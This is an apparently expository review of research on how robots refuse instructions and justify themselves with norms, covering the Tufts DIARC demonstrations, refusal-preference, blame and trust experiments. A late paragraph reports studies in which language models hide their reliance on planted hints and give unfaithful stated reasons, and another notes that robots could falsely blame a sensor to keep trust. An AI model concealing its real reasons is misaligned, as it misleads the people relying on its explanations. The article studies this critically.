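Scheutz and colleagues illustrated these with four filmed dialogues using two robots, a small humanoid Nao and a PR2, which can see and grasp objects.

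In one dialogue, a robot holding a knife is told to raise its arms, and it does. When the person then tells it to release the knife, it answers, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe." Under one of its rules, releasing a knife could harm a human if the robot's arms are raised and the human is in front of it. A second rule classes any action that could cause harm as unsafe, and a third forbids unsafe actions. The robot gives only the final reason to keep the answer short, but it could mention the possible harm if asked.

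A robot that says "I should not" means that a norm forbids something it could do, whereas "I cannot" means that it lacks the ability, so it might make sense to teach it or ask someone else. Another robot in the films, asked to squat, correctly says that it cannot because it does not know how to crouch down.

The article does not always distinguish "cannot" from "should not." When a person tells a robot to walk backward, it replies, "I cannot move back because I do not have rear sensors." The robot can move backward, but it refuses because a safety rule forbids moving into an area that it can't check and that no trusted person has confirmed to be safe. "I should not" would have been more accurate, and the person would have learned that the obstacle was a lack of information.

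The person then tells the robot that the area is safe, and the robot replies that it can't know this because it does not trust them. Scheutz and colleagues call this reply "painfully transparent" and suggest that the robot could instead say it accepts facts only from certain people. They also point out that revealing whom the robot trusts could help an impostor. Still, checks on authority and trust provide the kind of protection that the 2019 dialogue system lacked, since it let anyone change its norms.

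The four dialogues are demonstrations, and the article includes no measure of how people reacted to them. Scheutz and colleagues cite earlier experiments from the lab in which a hidden operator controlled the robot. These suggested that people accept refusals, especially when the robot gives a reason. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately. Trust fell about as much at first whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better with an explanation.

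### Which reason people want to hear

Some instructions are both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these two reasons people want the robot to give. The researchers work outside the Tufts lab, although two of them, Gordon Briggs and Tom Williams, had contributed to DIARC.

Ninety-seven people recruited online watched videos in which a Nao robot stands between two actors, one awake and the other, Gabbie, asleep. The first actor tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, ordered from easiest to hardest for the robot. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, ordered from least to most wrong. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and, for each, picked the reply they preferred from four options, which produced 291 choices. All four replies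 began with "I cannot do that". One stopped there, while the others added that the act would be wrong, that the robot would probably or certainly fail, or both. The stated chance of failure was 10 per cent for pushing, 50 for dropping and 100 for throwing.

| Reason given in the reply | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The norm only | 132 | 45% |
| The norm and the incapacity | 126 | 43% |
| Neither | 20 | 7% |
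| The incapacity only | 13 | 4% |

In 258 of the 291 choices, people wanted to hear about the norm. They were almost evenly divided on whether the robot should also mention its inability. Some thought mentioning it weakened the moral point. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted the full reasoning, or hoped the person would stop insisting if they knew the robot could not do it.

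These preferences hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. In the analysis, the results were more than 7,000 times more likely if these factors had no effect than if they had one. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because each person made three choices, but all 291 choices were analyzed as independent.

The study also gave replies citing incapacity little chance to seem useful, because participants already knew how hard each action was for the robot. All the requests were objectionable to some degree, and even tipping an empty cup over Gabbie scored an average of 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. People might prefer a different answer when the norm is minor or in dispute. The experiment did not compare "I cannot" with "I should not", since even the purely moral reply began with "I cannot".

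DIARC checks a robot's abilities before its norms. If it stopped at the first failure, a robot told to throw hot coffee at someone would refuse by saying it was bad at throwing, which was the least popular of the four replies in the experiment. Scheutz and colleagues recognised in 2022 that several reasons for refusing might apply at once, and that the robot would then need further processing to decide what to tell the person. The experiment suggests that the robot should check its norms even when it has already found that it can't do what was asked.

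### Norms for understanding requests

More recent work from the lab uses norms to interpret what people ask for. *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution* (Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, 2024) demonstrated this on an autonomous assistive robot that took instructions in English. If someone asks for "a mug" when clean and dirty ones are nearby, the norm of drinking from clean cups suggests they want a clean one, but if they are washing up, they probably mean a dirty one.

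Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, turned such cases into a test for language models and found that the models they tried applied norms inconsistently, even in nearly identical scenes. They first checked 120 scenes with 210 people and kept the 51 in which the object they expected people to choose, given the norm, got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in these scenes, only 31 to 65 per cent of people, depending on the norm, chose that object alone, though many others chose it along with another object. People may disagree even about which dish to pick up, and this is a difficulty for spoken justification as well. An explanation that begins "I should not, because…" can persuade only listeners who accept the norm that follows.

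## The argument that accountability and trust require honest justifications

Some listeners will reject the norms a robot cites, but Arnold and colleagues argued in *Explaining in Time* that a robot working among people should still be able to cite them. They also argued that the reasons it gives must be the ones it acted on. Their case comes down to four claims:

1. People judge robots by social norms and blame them for breaking those norms.
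2. When a robot breaks a norm, people can judge the act only if they know which other norm competed with it and what else the robot could have done.
3. A stated reason that played no part in the decision misleads people.
4. A robot must therefore represent norms internally, use them to choose its actions, and take its stated reasons from them.

Their example for the second claim is a robot with a low battery that stays still because a child is blocking its charging station. Anyone who doesn't know about the child will think the robot has simply failed to recharge. The claim is too strong, since a person in the same room can see the child and needs no explanation. It holds when the competing norm or the alternatives are hidden from the people judging the robot.

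### Three demands and a time limit

Arnold and colleagues want explanations to cover causes, purposes and norms. The causal part describes what in the robot, and in its picture of the world, produced the action. A robot may drop a cup because its gripper is faulty or because it misheard an instruction to let go, and these causes call for different remedies. A pattern can predict the behaviour without explaining it. For example, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

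The purpose is what the robot was trying to do. Knowing it helps people predict what the robot will do next. If the robot went to a corner to fetch a ball, it would presumably have gone to the opposite corner had the ball been there. The normative part identifies which rule the action followed or broke, and why.

An explanation must also come in time. On a boardwalk near Los Angeles, a bystander tried to call the police to a fight by pressing the buttons on a patrol robot. The buttons did not call the police, and the robot went on discouraging litter. A later audit of its software would have been no use to the bystander, who needed to know at once that the robot could not help.

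In Pittsburgh, a Starship delivery robot waited for a crossing light on the ramp from the pavement to the road, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. The designers promised to change the robot's map. Arnold and colleagues object that if a robot has no concept of blocking someone or being asked to move, people must fix such problems afterwards, perhaps too late to prevent harm. This is a better argument for robots that act on norms than for robots that explain themselves, because the student needed the robot to move, and even a perfect explanation of its route would not have done that.

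To deal with time pressure, the lab has the robot hold back details until someone asks for them. This reduces talking, but each new "why" question can still require slow planning. Arnold and colleagues don't demand explanations from every machine. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, only has to win, and a Mars rover may not need to explain itself to engineers who already understand it.

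### Whom people blame

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues tested the first claim in three online experiments. Participants read about four miners who were about to die in a train with failed brakes. An agent could save them by an action that would kill another miner. The agent was a human repairman, an artificial intelligence, a mechanical-looking robot or a humanoid robot. Participants learned whether the agent had acted, then rated how much blame it deserved on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible".

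| Experiment and agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|
| First, human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In these two experiments, people blamed the human more for sacrificing one miner and the mechanical robot more for letting four die. They judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, although the text described both robots in the same words and only the drawings differed.

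The pattern was inconsistent across experiments. In the first, it disappeared when the story drew attention to the single miner. The second experiment, the largest with 941 participants, did not reproduce it, and participants blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting. In the third, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .08). A text-only comparison in that experiment gave F(1,175) = 3.55, which the paper reports as p = .031, but the usual two-sided value is about .06.

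The evidence that most people will blame a robot at all is firmer. Depending on the experiment, between 23 and 35.5 per cent of participants explicitly refused to blame an artificial agent. In earlier studies, people who objected had said that robots lack moral capacities or that the programmers were responsible. So the first claim holds for a majority, at least when they read about imaginary robots. If people do expect different things of robots and humans, designers can't simply copy human norms into a robot. A robot might truthfully explain that it did nothing because a person in its place should have done nothing, and be blamed more for it.

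### Explanation and justification

An explanation gives the reasons for a robot's act, while a justification defends the act. In 2020, Kasenberg and colleagues wrote that comparing the robot's behaviour with the best alternative "functions as a justification". In 2021, Arnold and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, wrote that justification "is not the exact demand being made". They feared that demanding justifications would encourage designers to put moral language into a robot's replies whether or not a norm had guided the robot's action. They wanted an accurate account of the act and did not aim to absolve the robot. Later in the article, however, they say that comparing the act with the best alternative can form a justification.

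The two positions are compatible, because one sentence can both explain and justify a choice. When the robot in ShopWorld says that taking the watch would have meant stealing it, this explains the choice, because the rule against theft decided it. It also justifies the choice to anyone who agrees that theft is worse than an incomplete shopping trip. But an accurate report of a rule is not evidence that the rule is good. If a designer swapped the two priorities, the robot would steal the watch and report, just as accurately, that leaving it behind would have broken a more important rule.

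In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) builds this requirement into the definition of justified agency. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley gives the example of a driver who speeds, runs red lights and drives onto the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. When asked about it later, the driver says that saving a life mattered more than traffic law.

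Langley conjectures that any system with the first two abilities will also have the third, because designers can treat norms as another kind of goal. The Tufts robot offers some support for this, since it handles its shopping goal and its rule against theft in the same way. But the robot follows whatever rules people give it, so it meets Langley's definition only when those rules are also society's norms. A robot that stole on a thief's orders would not have justified agency, even if it could fully explain its behaviour.

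### Reasons that did not guide the decision

Arnold and colleagues imagine a robot that hurts someone and says it was only trying to help. They call such talk "crass and manipulative" if the norm the robot cites has no necessary connection with how it chooses its actions.

The lab's researchers conclude that an explanation should not "simulate, approximate, or hypothesize", but they also say that their own comparison of the chosen trajectory with an alternative "well approximates" the robot's reasoning. The robot works out the alternative only after someone asks. Langley would instead have an agent store the options it considers and its reasons for preferring one while it decides, then retrieve them later. Still, the lab's method is faithful in the most important respect. The robot cannot cite a norm that it doesn't use, because the same rules and priorities produce both its choice and the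 comparison.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, deny that trust requires this kind of access to a system's reasons. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Suppose a man donates blood to get a free test for a disease he may have. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

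On their view, people can trust a system that is reliable and whose decisions are supported by good normative reasons, even if nobody can say what caused those decisions. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol without a complete account of how it works, because of the trials and institutions behind it. An appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not ordinarily ask what motivated the judge. Understanding a system also does not guarantee trust in it. If a simple, fully transparent program for allocating donor organs penalised patients who drove red sports cars, people who understood it would trust it less.

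Babic and colleagues accept part of the third claim, however. They criticise LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that explain a complex model's output by fitting a simpler model to it afterwards. People who mistake these explanations for the real reasons become more disillusioned with the system when they learn otherwise. The researchers propose that developers stop promising motivating reasons and that humans defend the decisions on moral grounds. A hospital could check, for instance, whether its program had prioritised the sickest patients and whether it had overlooked illness more often in Black patients than in white ones.

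This works best for an institution that has time to examine many decisions. A pedestrian facing a robot sees only one and wants to know what the robot will do next. Suppose the robot near the charging station had stopped because of a motor fault. "Moving might have hit the child" would be a good normative reason for staying still, but it would not help predict what the robot would do once someone had repaired the motor. The actual reason is useful for prediction even when a different one would justify the act. Babic and colleagues also favour models that people can understand directly, where these are practical, so their objection is strongest in settings too complex for a planner like the lab's.

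Language models can give fluent reasons in such settings, but those reasons are often unfaithful. In a common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question, then check whether a model that relies on the hint admits it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on models from several families. Models across the families failed to acknowledge hints, though at very different rates. In every family, models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. They also acknowledged some hints in their intermediate reasoning but not in their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer gets a less honest account.

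Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research that includes two studies in which models' written reasoning tended to be faithful when they needed it to perform the task. This fits the lab's position, because a stated reason is most dependable when the decision could not have been made without it.

### Who answers for the norms

Some people fear that designers will use the fourth claim, that robots need norms of their own, to escape responsibility. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) questioned the case for giving robots moral reasoning, including the argument that public trust requires it. Arnold and colleagues respond to van Wynsberghe that a genuine explanation in terms of norms "does not let designers off the hook". It involves no claim that the robot is a moral being, and it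 keeps the norms explicit and traceable in the design.

This is a good reply for rules that a designer wrote. If the robot in ShopWorld stole because theft had too low a priority, an investigator could find that priority and ask who set it. The reply is weaker once users can change the rules in conversation, as they could in the lab's 2019 system. Tracing responsibility would then require a record of who added or removed each rule. A robot that says "I must not" might also draw blame towards itself and away from its makers. The lab asked the 89 participants in its experiment about understanding and trust, but not about whom they would hold responsible.

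Machine learning raises a further difficulty. Scott Robbins has argued that once people know which considerations should decide a case, they no longer need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school, for example, might agree to admit students on college grades and test scores alone, then let a program find the best combination. A robot could likewise take its norms from people and learn how much weight to give each one. It could still cite those norms truthfully, but nobody would have chosen the ranking it used to settle a conflict between them.

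The norms also do not have to be part of the planner. Neufeld and van Berkel's taxi has a separate narrator module, and the norms that module cites actually restricted what the taxi could do. This satisfies the purpose of the fourth claim without requiring the whole robot to reason in logic.

Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation when automated decisions affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* summary, the EU's later AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer, the organisation using the system, when decisions by certain high-risk systems significantly affect their health, safety or fundamental rights. A July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI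 Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before then.

### What honest reasons do to trust

Arnold and colleagues hope that explanations will support accountability without producing "overtrust", in which people rely on a robot more than they should. In ShopWorld, for example, an owner who trusts the robot too much may accept "impossible" as final and not look for a way round it. An honest reason may therefore help by reducing trust.

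Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, observed such a reduction. They had 44 students play two military missions in a computer game. A virtual partner, either a robot or a human, guided each student past hidden explosives. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, and the partner later explained why. In one mission it blamed an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

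The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and principled).

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
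| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, all three ratings recovered significantly. After the choice explanation, ability recovered somewhat, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further (p = .002). The students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no significant difference.

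The choice explanation, much like the Tufts robot's explanations, truthfully states that one aim outranked another. Here it revealed that the partner had put speed above the student's safety, so lower ratings for benevolence were reasonable. Kox and colleagues likewise say that the goal is well-calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. But the result gives manufacturers a reason to be dishonest, since a company that wanted people to like its robot would do better to have it blame a sensor. This makes the lab's insistence on genuine reasons more important.

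The experiment is a limited test of justification. The error explanation included an admission, "I failed to advise you correctly", which may have worked as an apology. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from the mission continuing safely. The choice explanation also defended a ranking that put the listener in danger, and people might respond differently to a robot that broke a minor rule to protect them.

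People can also distrust a reason because it doesn't sound believable. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, showed 292 people in the United States a picture and a short story in which a human or a Nao robot offers them a cookie, in some versions with two dollars for eating it. The human or robot says the cookies are left over from a meal with friends. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plausibility of this explanation at 5.45 on average for the human and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found it, the less they trusted whoever made the offer and the more they suspected bad intentions.

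Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it independently, so existing distrust of the robot may have made its story harder to believe. Even if implausibility does reduce trust, plausibility is a poor test of honesty. Participants could reject the robot's story because robots don't eat. They would have had no such clue if a robot had falsely blamed its sensor, and they might have doubted a true reason that sounded strange.
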